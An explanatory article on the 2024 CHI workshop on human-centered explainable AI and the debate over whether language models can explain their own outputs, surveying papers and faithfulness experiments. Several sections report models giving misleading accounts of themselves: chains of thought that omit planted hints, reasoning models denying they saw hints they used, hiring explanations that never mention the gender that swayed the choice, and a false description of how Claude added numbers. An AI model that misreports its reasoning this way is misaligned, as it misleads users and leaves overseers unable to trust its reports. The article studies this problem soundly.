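# The 2024 Human-Centered Explainable AI workshop at CHI and the question of explaining large language models

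## What the workshop was and how the series came to language models

The Human-Centered Explainable AI workshop (HCXAI) has met yearly since 2021 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. The fourth edition took place in Honolulu on 12 May 2024 and dealt with explaining large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on helping people understand why an AI system produced a given output. This is needed because many AI systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot see or understand what happens in between. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, for example, both the applicant and the loan officer who has to tell them want to know why. XAI researchers have often answered with feature attribution, a family of methods (SHAP and LIME are the best known) that score how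 much each input contributed to a prediction. The officer might see a chart showing that a steady income counted in the applicant's favor and two missed payments counted more heavily against them.

HCXAI grew out of a complaint that a chart explaining a model's output is not enough. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, their proposal for the 2022 workshop, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues asked whom AI should be explainable to. An engineer, a policymaker and a driver may all want to know why a self-driving car braked, but they need different answers. They argued that developers tend to design explanations for people like themselves. They also pointed to a study in which physicians became more or less receptive to a disease-risk model as their stress and fatigue changed, so an explanation that helps at a quiet desk may fail on a busy ward. Human-centered explainable AI is the view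 that explainability depends on who needs the explanation and why, not only on access to the algorithm.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike with the bank's model, a user can ask an LLM for the reasons behind its answer and get a fluent paragraph back, called a self-explanation. The model produces this paragraph the same way it produced the answer, by continuing the text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the paragraph describes the computation behind the answer.

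Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly report what produced the output. Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot which of two fridges to choose. It recommends the first and, when asked why, says that fridge uses less electricity. The explanation is plausible, and the claim about electricity may even be true. But if the buyer repeats the question with the fridges in the opposite order and the chatbot recommends the other one, then the order drove the choice and the explanation was unfaithful. A full printout of the model's arithmetic would be faithful but would not help the buyer.

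Researchers in XAI had accepted some gap of this kind well before chatbots. Ehsan and colleagues described growing work on "post-hoc" explanations, which convey an opaque model's decisions in a form ordinary users can follow, without setting out exactly how the model works. Some of the field's measures also focus more on users than on how the model works. One that they cited, an "explanation satisfaction scale", has eight items on topics such as understanding and trust, and it records what the user thinks of the explanation. The fridge buyer would probably have rated the electricity answer highly. They also listed objective tests, such as whether a user can predict the model's output. Such a test might catch the problem, because a buyer who believed the electricity answer would have wrongly predicted that the order of the fridges made no difference.

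### The first three editions

Upol Ehsan started the series as a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology and has led it ever since, according to *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, a profile published by Northeastern University, where he later worked. The profile puts total participation at more than 400 people from almost two dozen countries and ranks the workshop among the longest-running in CHI's history. The participation count comes from an employer, but it is consistent with the organisers' own figures for the early years.

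The first edition met online on 9 May 2021. In the call for papers, EasyChair's *HCXAI2021* (2021), the organisers asked for work on who receives an explanation, why they want it and where they use it. They thought the fast-growing field still lacked an agreed definition of its subject, as well as ways to evaluate explanations and guidelines for building them, and they wanted to move beyond purely algorithmic approaches. Tim Miller, whom they counted among the most influential researchers in XAI, gave the keynote. The organisers accepted 24 of more than 50 submissions, and more than 100 people from more than 14 countries attended. Participants came from law, design, psychology and public policy as well as machine learning. According to Ehsan and colleagues, they spent much of their time discussing how to evaluate XAI systems and what "human-centered" means in different settings.

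The second edition, in 2022, was also virtual. The organisers counted more than 220 participants and more than 110 submissions across the first two years, so the second workshop was about as large as the first or slightly larger. Its tone was more suspicious, and one session of papers dealt with explanations as dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate their users. The worry was that a company could add explanations to a system to make people rely on it more than they should. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation, took part in a fireside chat, a format the organisers preferred to a lecture because it left more room for questions.

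The 2022 organisers had already asked about explanations that cause harm nobody intends, such as one that sets off a cognitive bias and leads to too much trust. Ehsan and others later gave deliberate and unintended harms separate names. *MIRAGE* (2025), the call for another workshop he co-organised, at ACM IUI, reserves "dark patterns" for deliberate harms, such as trust-boosting placebos, and uses "explainability pitfalls" for unintended ones. A chatbot's plausible but unfaithful account of itself would usually be a pitfall. The fridge buyer could believe the story about electricity just because it reads well, even if no designer intended that.

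For 2023 the organisers chose the theme "coming of age" because they wanted to move from describing problems to acting on them. They asked how to design explanations that resist being used as dark patterns, who gets to decide which explanations users see, and how to stop companies from talking about ethics merely to look good. They also considered turning the workshop into a conference of its own. They planned a fully virtual event, partly because travel costs and visas keep many people away, and partly because they feared the rooms on site would be too small for the 100 to 125 participants they expected. The CHI conference programme lists the workshop as remote only.

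The organisers paid little attention to language models when they drew up that plan. Their guiding questions used self-driving cars and automated lending as examples, and none named a language model. The underlying puzzle did come up in online discussion around the 2023 workshop, through a comparison with people. People's explanations of their own behaviour also differ from its actual causes, which raises the question of whether we tolerate that gap in people but not in machines. The comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who demands perfectly faithful explanations, but it leaves open how large the gap is in a language model and whether users know about it.

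### The 2024 workshop

A year later the HCXAI workshop was titled "Reloading Explainability in the Era of Large Language Models". ACM CHI (2023) listed it as number 30 of 40, a one-day event on Sunday 12 May in room 324. People could take part in Honolulu or remotely, whereas the earlier editions had been virtual. Four of the 40 workshops that year had LLMs in their titles, and another group met in a nearby room on the same day to discuss how to evaluate and audit them.

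Eight people organised HCXAI: Ehsan and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, Elizabeth Watkins of Intel Labs, Philipp Wintersberger of the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria, Carina Manger and Andreas Riener of Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, Sunnie S. Y. Kim of Princeton University, and Niels van Berkel of Aalborg University in Denmark. All but Kim and van Berkel had been on the 2023 team.

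The organisers' central question, stated in the abstract of their proposal, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024), was whether "opening the black box" is still a realistic goal for XAI. The point of the 2022 edition, subtitled "Beyond Opening the Black-Box of AI", was that opening the box would not be enough, because it matters who looks inside. In 2024 the organisers went further and asked whether anyone could open it at all. There is reason for doubt, since companies keep the inner workings of many leading models private, and even a researcher with full access faces billions of unlabelled numbers.

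The organisers wanted four things out of the day:

- analysis frameworks that people could act on
- concrete design guidelines
- evaluation methods that transfer from one setting to another
- principles for accountability

They had asked for the same four in 2023, before language models became the topic. In effect, they were betting that human-centered methods from the era of loan models and self-driving cars would carry over. The proposal's reading list also suggests this. Judging by their titles, only three of its 24 references are about language models: Steven Bills and colleagues on using such models to explain the neurons of other language models, Teresa Datta and John Dickerson on evaluating LLMs with methods from XAI, and Q. Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan on transparency. An earlier reference, from 2019, is also close to the problem of self-explanation. In it, Ehsan, Riedl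 and colleagues covered software that generates rationales for an AI system's behaviour, and how people perceive those rationales. Studying perception addresses half of the problem, which is whether an explanation seems plausible.

At the main event, Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and Kush Varshney of IBM Research discussed AI governance and policymaking, with the stated aim of taking explainable AI beyond academia. Varshney had co-written a 2021 overview of human-centered XAI with Liao. The subject suited the fourth item on the organisers' list. People who must answer for a decision, or who regulate those who do, need to know whether an explanation is true of the system, because a convincing but false one could seriously harm them.

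The organisers also announced that they were "opening things up", because practitioners and policymakers had told them over four years that they lacked the time and resources to submit a paper. This suggests people could attend without submitting a paper.

The conference programme does not list the accepted papers. Only those that their authors posted under the workshop's name can be traced, and these are a minority if the organisers accepted about as many as in 2021, when there were 24. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) made a conceptual argument for the claim in its title. *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) dealt with the social side of how people see these systems. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported from MIT Lincoln Laboratory on building explanations into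 a cybersecurity tool. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) returned to the workshop's question that October, at another conference, in *Explainable AI Reloaded*.

### From chatbots to agents

The fifth edition was held on Saturday 26 April 2025, at CHI in Yokohama. The programme from ACM CHI (2024) lists four themes. Two concerned whom explanations serve: how citizens could take part in making civic AI explainable, and how to give more weight to problems of explanation in the Global South. A third linked HCXAI to audits, public policy and companies' own rules for responsible AI, much the same topics that Haven and Varshney had covered. The fourth was hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce fluent but false statements, which the organisers hoped to address with explainability benchmarks, or standard tests.

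Hallucination and unfaithful explanation are related but different failures. A hallucinated statement is wrong about the world, and a reader can often catch it with a good reference book. An unfaithful explanation can be wrong about the model even when everything it says about the world is true, as with the fridge that really does use less electricity. Checking facts, whether with a reference book or a benchmark, would not reveal that error.

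The sixth edition took place in Barcelona on Monday 13 April 2026, in two 90-minute sessions. Only Ehsan and Riener remained from the 2024 organisers, in a team of six. ACM CHI (2025) gives the subject as agentic AI, meaning systems built on LLMs that plan several steps ahead, use software tools with consequences in the real world and coordinate with other systems. The organisers argued that existing methods of explanation fall short for these systems, and that their own expanded frameworks struggle too, because users need to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks along the way and even why a response is taking so long. Much of that explanation has to come before the action, because someone who has let an agent delete files or send a payment may not get a second try, whereas the fridge buyer could simply swap the order of the options and ask again.

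## The arguments about whether a language model can explain itself

Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research Cambridge argues in his workshop paper that a chatbot's account of its own reasons only looks like an explanation. He contrasts it with what he calls mechanismal explanations, such as SHAP and LIME, which are derived from the model's actual structure, data or computation. When a SHAP chart shows that two missed payments counted against a loan applicant, the chart's scores come from running the bank's model on that application, so another model could reach the same verdict with different scores.

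The argument concerns an output, O, and an explanation of it, E. In the fridge example, O is the recommendation of the first fridge and E is the paragraph about electricity. The model writes E the same way it writes O, one token after another. A mechanismal explanation would have to draw on facts about the run that produced O, such as the training data behind it or the activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to each token). Sarkar reasons that if the model cannot access those facts while it writes E, it is "theoretically impossible" for E to reflect them.

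Sarkar argues that a language model cannot explain itself. He calls its attempts "exoplanations", meaning text that looks like an explanation of an output but is not grounded in the process that produced it. The prefix is short for "exogenous", or coming from outside. He considers even "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous a label, because it implies that the model looked back at what it had done.

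On this view, E does not describe how the model arrived at O, even when the user asks for both together. Sarkar's example is a prompt that asks for the capital of France and an explanation of the answer. The request for an explanation can change the answer, and may improve it, because the model processes the whole prompt before it starts to write. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper that accepts Sarkar's premise, argues that this creates a further problem, because a faithful explanation needs a decision that is separate from the explaining, and a request for reasons can alter the decision.

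Sarkar's discussion of the single prompt does not consider whether the answer or the explanation comes first. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, as in a chain of thought, every token of the reasoning is part of the input from which it computes the answer. The reasoning is then part of the process that produces the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards. It may still be unfaithful, since the model can write one line of reasoning and compute the answer in some other way, but that has to be tested by experiment and does not follow from how the text is generated.

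### Does the model have access to its own process?

The argument depends on the premise that the model has no access to the process that produced O. Sarkar introduces this premise with an "if" and then treats it as settled, although the design of current LLMs gives some reason to doubt it.

These models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers and keep some of the intermediate results from every layer. When the model reaches a later token, each layer can look up what the same layer kept for all the earlier ones, a step called attention. So while the chatbot writes its paragraph about electricity, it can use not only the earlier text but also results it computed as it read the two fridge descriptions and picked one. If the order of the fridges influenced the choice, those results could still contain some trace of that.

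Within one conversation, "theoretically impossible" is too strong, but the model's access to its earlier computations is limited. What the last layers computed for one token can reach later tokens only at those same last layers, or through the chosen word itself. If the buyer pastes the recommendation into a new chat without the original question, the model computes fresh results that may not match the old ones.

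A model's access to its internal states does not show that it uses them to explain itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a language model uses its internal states for everything it does. A model that labels a film review as negative uses them too, and nobody calls that introspection. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They would count only something like the reflective case as introspection in the strong sense. Accurate reports would not be enough to establish it, because a simple rule that reports altered activations whenever one number passes a threshold could be right every time.

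Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a weaker standard. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. That would be enough for someone who wants to know why a chatbot chose a fridge, but it still excludes many self-reports. When they asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process, the reply included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which Gemini had no means of doing. They attribute the claim to mimicry, because the training data contain many people's descriptions of how they write. They allow that other parts of the account could loosely match something real, since the rhyme scheme of the first lines did influence the later ones.

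The way these models learn also gives reason to expect mimicry. The online essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that a model spends most of its training predicting text that others wrote, and that knowing its own internal states would help it little in predicting how a stranger's Reddit comment continues. Later training rewards answers that people like or that pass a check, so a convincing explanation can earn a reward even if it doesn't describe the model accurately. However, the essay's author thinks developers could deliberately train models to introspect.

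Models sometimes appear to use their access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some Claude models consulted earlier internal states when judging whether they had meant to say a word, and that a model could then invent a reason for having said it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed that a smaller open model could detect changes made only to the stored states of an earlier turn, though it denied them by default. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models can report on a small set of their internal representations but not on a much larger volume of other processing.

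Sarkar's claim that a language model cannot explain itself therefore goes too far, but his practical point holds. A model's explanation is an output like any other, and asking for one does not get the user a more reliable kind of statement. The fridge buyer cannot tell from the explanation whether any internal state of the model informed it, and would need a test, such as swapping the fridges, to find out.

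*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that the standard is unfair, because it treats explaining as tracing a mechanism, which people cannot do either. On this view, people can't report which neurons fired when they chose a fridge, but they can give reasons for the choice, and so can models. Sarkar agrees about people, and thinks their explanations work well enough in everyday life without any neurology. But this argument answers only the demand that a chatbot report its activations, not the objection that it gave the wrong reason. "I tend to pick whichever option comes first" is also a reason, and in the fridge case it would have been the correct one.

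### What false explanations do, and Sarkar's remedy

Sarkar's main example of harm involves the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT, which replied that one case was real and could be found on legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. Their firm later called this an honest mistake and said it had not thought that software could invent cases.

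The example fits the argument less well than Sarkar suggests. The lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases existed, a factual question that a Westlaw search would have settled, rather than why it had cited them. But they did share the assumption Sarkar criticizes, that a model's second answer can confirm its first.

He lists three harms. People become confident in false statements, as the lawyers did. They stop examining the logic and evidence for themselves. And when they discover that the explanations do not describe the model, they may lose trust in AI systems altogether, even where that trust was earned. For the first two harms, he relies on older research, which found that irrelevant information can make a request more persuasive, that users trust meaningless explanations, and that they can trust interpretability tools too much. The last finding weakens his contrast, because such tools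 offer the mechanistic explanations he considers genuine. People could still accept a faithful explanation without thinking.

Sarkar also calls it a dark pattern to present an exoplanation as an explanation to users who expect a real one. Under the later usage, which reserves "dark pattern" for deliberate harm, whether the term applies would depend on what the company knew and intended.

Sarkar's remedy starts from what users need, which is usually help deciding whether the output is correct, how to fix it if not, and whether they can rely on it. When an AI system writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does is far more useful than explaining the model that wrote it. Some of this help can come from outside the model, such as separate software that describes the formula in words, or links to web pages that the user can open. Sarkar calls these true explanations. That seems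 generous for links, because a page can confirm that a statement is correct even if it wasn't the model's reason for making the statement.

He proposes that a model asked to explain itself should first give the disclaimer "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", then offer arguments for and against its answer and repeat that these are not an explanation. The fridge buyer might read that the first fridge uses less electricity but has a smaller freezer. Both points concern the fridge, so the buyer can check and weigh them without knowing anything about the chatbot. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend much the same for medicine, where a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

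This is a sensible use of what LLMs do well, but the model generates the arguments in the same way as everything else, so they can be false. If the lawyers had asked for the case against one of their invented precedents, they might have received more invented law. The proposal protects only people who are able and willing to check. Sarkar's evidence that it would work is indirect. He cites findings that guiding questions improve reading comprehension and that people reason better when an AI system frames its explanations as questions, but he did not test the disclaimer. Its wording would also need to change, because "incapable" is stronger than the evidence on access supports. A warning that the model's account of itself may be wrong would be easier to defend.

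### Explaining what surrounds the model

Ehsan and Riedl, two of the workshop's organisers, give the user's decision even more priority over the mechanism than Sarkar does. *Explainable AI Reloaded* opens with a relative of Ehsan's, a high-school student they call Nadeem, who asked in February 2023 whether ChatGPT could help with his homework by summarising papers. They tried it on one of their own papers. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and the place of publication. It also listed three dimensions in the paper's framework (social, technical and cultural) when the original had only the first two, an error Ehsan almost missed.

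Ehsan and Riedl then ask whether opening the black box would have helped Nadeem. Even with full access to the model, he could not have understood the raw numbers. Researchers at OpenAI had worked out what makes individual neurons in a language model activate, but Ehsan and Riedl doubt that knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help anyone use ChatGPT for homework.

Their claim that "we will not understand what we see" inside a model has held up less well than the point about Nadeem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool that turns a model's intermediate state into a short list of words. In one example, the list shows that the model has registered a bug in the code it is reading. Experts can now read some of what is inside a model, but a student with a deadline still could not unless a company built such readings into its product.

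Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what a user can do with the information in it. A good explanation might help someone change the input, contest a decision or learn when not to use the system. They argue that many deployed XAI systems failed because their explanations told users what they already knew, took too much effort to verify or gave them nothing they could use. They suggest three ways to produce better explanations without examining the model's internals.

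Social transparency means showing users who did what with an AI system's outputs, when and why. In Ehsan and Riedl's example, a software seller named Aziz uses an AI tool that recommends a price for a client and shows the main factors behind it, including sales quotas, costs and what other clients pay. Aziz makes the offer, and the client finds it too high and walks out. With social transparency, he would have seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendations, and that a director named Jess had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. None of this was in the model. Ehsan and Riedl report that, in a study with users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, such notes helped people judge how far to trust the AI and when to contest it. The method works even if the model is completely closed, but it needs colleagues who have faced similar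 recommendations and written down what they did, so it can't help Nadeem, who is alone with a chatbot and a paper nobody else has asked about.

For a case like Nadeem's, probing the model from outside is more promising. Ehsan and Riedl propose software that breaks a user's question into smaller, related ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets those wrong, the user has reason to distrust the main answer. Nadeem could have checked the authors' names against the first page of the paper, and finding them wrong would have warned him about the rest of the summary. Ehsan and Riedl cite evidence that such challenging questions make users better at judging which answers to trust. Correct answers to the easy questions are weaker evidence, since the model may still fail on the hard one.

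Probing a model from outside can also reveal something about the reasons for its output, which complicates Sarkar's picture. LIME, one of his standard examples of a mechanismal explanation, works without access to the model's internals. It alters the input many times and records how the output changes. The buyer who swaps the fridges does the same on a small scale. These explanations rest on evidence about the model's behaviour, which anyone who can send it questions can collect.

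The remaining route, "seamful" design, shows users where the designers' assumptions fail. Ehsan and Riedl compare it to a map of the Wi-Fi dead zones in a house, which doesn't improve the signal but shows people where not to sit. A seam might arise when a company deploys an AI system in South Asia that was developed with data from North America. To find seams, a design team imagines how the system could go wrong and asks what the team would have to do to cause that failure. It then decides which seams to reveal and which to hide. Ehsan and Riedl report that the 43 AI users in a design study found that the method exposed blind spots and gave them more control. Choosing what to hide is itself risky, because a company has an interest in concealing seams that would put customers off.

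All three routes can produce actionable explanations without revealing the model's own reasons. Aziz learns why the price was wrong for this client, but not why the tool suggested it. Often he would not need to know. Ehsan and Riedl define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question, and some answers lie outside the model. For instance, the make-up of the training data can explain why a facial recognition system misclassified women of colour more often than other people. But a rejected loan applicant who suspects that the bank's model counted their postcode against them is asking about the model itself, and notes from loan officers would not answer that question. Herrewijnen and colleagues also favour actionability, but they insist that it complements faithfulness and cannot replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They are right when the action depends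 on the model's reasons. For example, the applicant might pay off a debt that was given as the reason for the rejection, which would not help if the postcode was decisive.

### Crediting a model with a role it does not have

Users may believe a model's reasons because of who they take it to be. Ferrario and colleagues describe an LLM as a role-playing device. Its technical function, composing text by predicting the next token, is the same for every user, but its social functions depend on the setting and on the role (such as psychiatrist) and persona (such as empathetic or polite) that people assign to it. Designers assign these on purpose, but users also assign their own. Ferrario and colleagues call it social misattribution when the users' assignments differ from the designers' intentions or exceed what the system can do.

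In Ferrario and colleagues' main example, a person with depression uses an application designed only for therapeutic support. The person starts to treat it as a "digital psychiatrist", although it lacks a psychiatrist's expertise, has no authority to prescribe and follows no professional code. After a few good conversations, the person also believes that it feels empathy and genuinely wants to help. The person then gives its advice a weight that nothing in the system justifies, and becomes easier to manipulate. Ferrario and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT-3.5 prescribed medication for anxiety or depression.

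They also argue that an LLM cannot genuinely simulate empathy, because that would require understanding the user's psychology and circumstances. This is debatable, since simulating a trait may require only convincing behaviour. Their warning does not depend on this claim, and is if anything more urgent when the behaviour is convincing.

The same mistake can affect how people receive explanations. A user who has accepted the application as a psychiatrist will probably take its reasons for advice as clinical judgement. The New York lawyers treated ChatGPT somewhat like a colleague who remembered where the citations came from. Comșa and Shanahan interpret Gemini's story about its elephant poem as role play, with Gemini playing a poet looking back on a draft.

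To counter this, Ferrario and colleagues propose adding a fifth question to the who, what, when and why of social transparency, which asks what social attributions the user is making and which are justified for the system in that setting. They suggest two ways to answer it. Organisations could work with users from different backgrounds to publish lists of suitable and unsuitable roles and personas, with examples. Software could also look for signs of misattribution during a conversation and warn the user when the risk passes a threshold. They suggest comparing these warnings with a fixed on-screen disclaimer, but leave the details and testing to future work. Detection would be hard, because someone who types "thanks, doctor" may be joking, and someone who is badly mistaken may never say so. The list of roles is easier to provide, and unlike the notes from Aziz's colleagues, it could reach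 a person who talks to a chatbot alone at home.

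## What experiments show about models' accounts of themselves

Most research on faithfulness is based on the fridge buyer's test of swapping the options and asking again. Researchers cannot look up the true reason for an answer, so they change one thing in the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that thing. If the answer changes but the explanation leaves out the cause, the explanation is incomplete.

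In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent and compassionate man of 54. Candidate B was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. The model chose B 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, B's share fell to 30%, so gender had affected the choice, but the explanations still never mentioned it.

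The stated reasons shifted to fit the choice. One explanation for choosing B was that only B's description mentioned problem-solving. After the swap, one explanation for choosing A was that a 54-year-old probably had more life and work experience. Either could have convinced a hiring manager, who would have had to run both versions many times to notice the bias. The swap shows that the explanations left out something that moved the choice by 44 percentage points. Further swaps would be needed to test whether age and skills also had an influence.

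### The early tests

Sarkar's paper cites two earlier studies of this kind. In one, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted biases in prompts and read the resulting chains of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the prompt contained worked multiple-choice examples whose correct answer always came first, the models followed the pattern. In another version, the prompt suggested an answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the suggestion shifted the models' answers significantly, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

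Turpin and colleagues also asked models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, and added a weak piece of evidence about each person. Some of the models' explanations cited this evidence to justify a choice that rested on a stereotype.

The models wrote these chains of thought before answering, yet still left out a cause of their answers. The design works well because the researchers know which cause they planted. But they chose tasks to provoke unfaithful explanations, so the results don't measure how often such explanations occur in ordinary use.

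Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that could be checked with a second query. In their example, a model rejects a résumé for a senior software job. The user asks the model to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept it, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The user then submits the edited résumé in a new chat, because a model with the earlier request still in its context might accept the résumé just to comply. If the model accepts it in the new chat, the explanation passes what they call a self-consistency check.

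They ran these checks on five open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using four tasks that included judging film reviews and answering questions about short stories. Besides edits that should reverse the answer, they tested two other kinds of explanation, in which the model either listed the words it needed or blacked them out itself. Once those words were hidden, the model should be unable to answer.

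The results varied by model, task and kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model was reliable at reversing its verdict on film reviews but not at the other tasks. When it listed important words, it did well on two other tasks but poorly on film reviews. Mistral, a much smaller model, was surprisingly good at listing the words that mattered in reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the large Llama 2 model. Madsen and colleagues concluded that users cannot trust self-explanations in general.

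Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check doesn't prove a model is unable to explain itself, because another prompt might have worked. But ordinary users won't try several prompts, so a failure under a natural one is still a problem. Passing doesn't prove that a model can explain itself, either. A model can change "excellent" to "terrible" in a review and then call the review negative based on what it learned about how people use those words, without using any information about its earlier verdict. It could also pass by blacking out the whole review, which would be useless to the reader, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

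*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how small the edit is and whether it touches the words that people marked as important. Measuring the edit's size helps rule out trivial passes. Checking it against the marked words is closer to measuring plausibility, since a model may rely on words that no person would choose.

### Comparing what a model cites with what moves it

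Most explanations that people read are ordinary paragraphs, which a self-consistency check cannot handle but which Matton and colleagues designed their method for. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and writes versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers ask the model being tested each version 50 times and compute two numbers for each concept.

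The first is the concept's causal effect. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the change doesn't affect the model's distribution of answers and grows as the distributions before and after the change become more different. Applying the formula directly to the percentages in the nurse example gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The second number is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, which for gender was zero. On this definition, explanations are faithful to the extent that the two numbers correlate across concepts. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts more often the larger their effects are, and a negative score means that they tend to cite the concepts that mattered least. In practice, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions, because 50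 answers give a noisy estimate.

On 30 of the ambiguous social questions that Turpin and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the ranking may be due to chance, but the two more advanced models were not clearly better.

Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, which asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations all cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the wealth information, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help, so the ambiguity it cited could not have been the whole reason for its caution. The researchers suspect the caution came from safety training, which teaches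 models to avoid judging people by social group. GPT-3.5 had a higher overall score, but its explanations more often hid social bias, which may be worse for users.

The scores were lower on medical exam questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one question, a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice refused fluids and food. The patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude's choice of treatment more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it. It almost always cited the vital signs and the refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. A doctor who checked the answer against the evidence Claude cited would have missed the concept that most influenced it.

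The method is limited by small samples, occasional mistakes by the model that rewrites the questions, and the difficulty of separating concepts that usually occur together. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations at all. That is too dismissive of results like the one for nurses, where a swap and a count are enough to reveal the omission.

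There is also evidence in favour of self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped other language models predict what it would do next. Explanations from every main model tested raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Madsen and colleagues discuss, had found no correlation between how convincing an explanation was and how well it supported such predictions.

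These findings are compatible with the omissions, because GPT-3.5's remarks about skills could help someone predict many of its hiring decisions without revealing its preference for women as nurses. An explanation can therefore be informative on average and still omit the reason a particular candidate was rejected.

### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether these models mention hints planted in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that used a hint in their answers while denying they had seen one.

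How often a model appears to acknowledge a hint can depend on whether researchers read its chain of thought or its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the two in open models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of its chains of thought and 5.3% of its answers, although the older DeepSeek-R1 still mentioned the hint in 72.5% of its answers. A user who sees only the answer would often miss a cause that appears in the chain of thought.

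Those percentages come from a keyword search, which can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement. When *Lie to Me* graded faithfulness with two automated methods, one gave 69.7% overall and the other 82.6%. The results differed most for hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user. Differences between studies may therefore come from the grading as much as from the models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right if "faithful" means that the stated reasoning helped produce the answer. A hint might draw a model's attention to one option, and the model might then work through real evidence for it. If the fridge's position and its electricity use both affected the chatbot's choice, the paragraph about electricity would be true but incomplete. But the buyer most needed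 to know about the effect of position, so that they could swap the order and ask again.

### An addition computed one way and described another

All these tests infer the cause of an answer from the model's behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with the model's own explanation. They built a substitute network out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which ones contributed to an answer. They could then suppress a feature in the original model to see whether the output changed as predicted.

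For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths in the model. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in that longer conversation and found the same two paths.

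They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately because it produced correct answers. This is good evidence for the mimicry that Comșa and Shanahan suspected in Gemini's story about its elephant poem. The school method correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but the model didn't use it.

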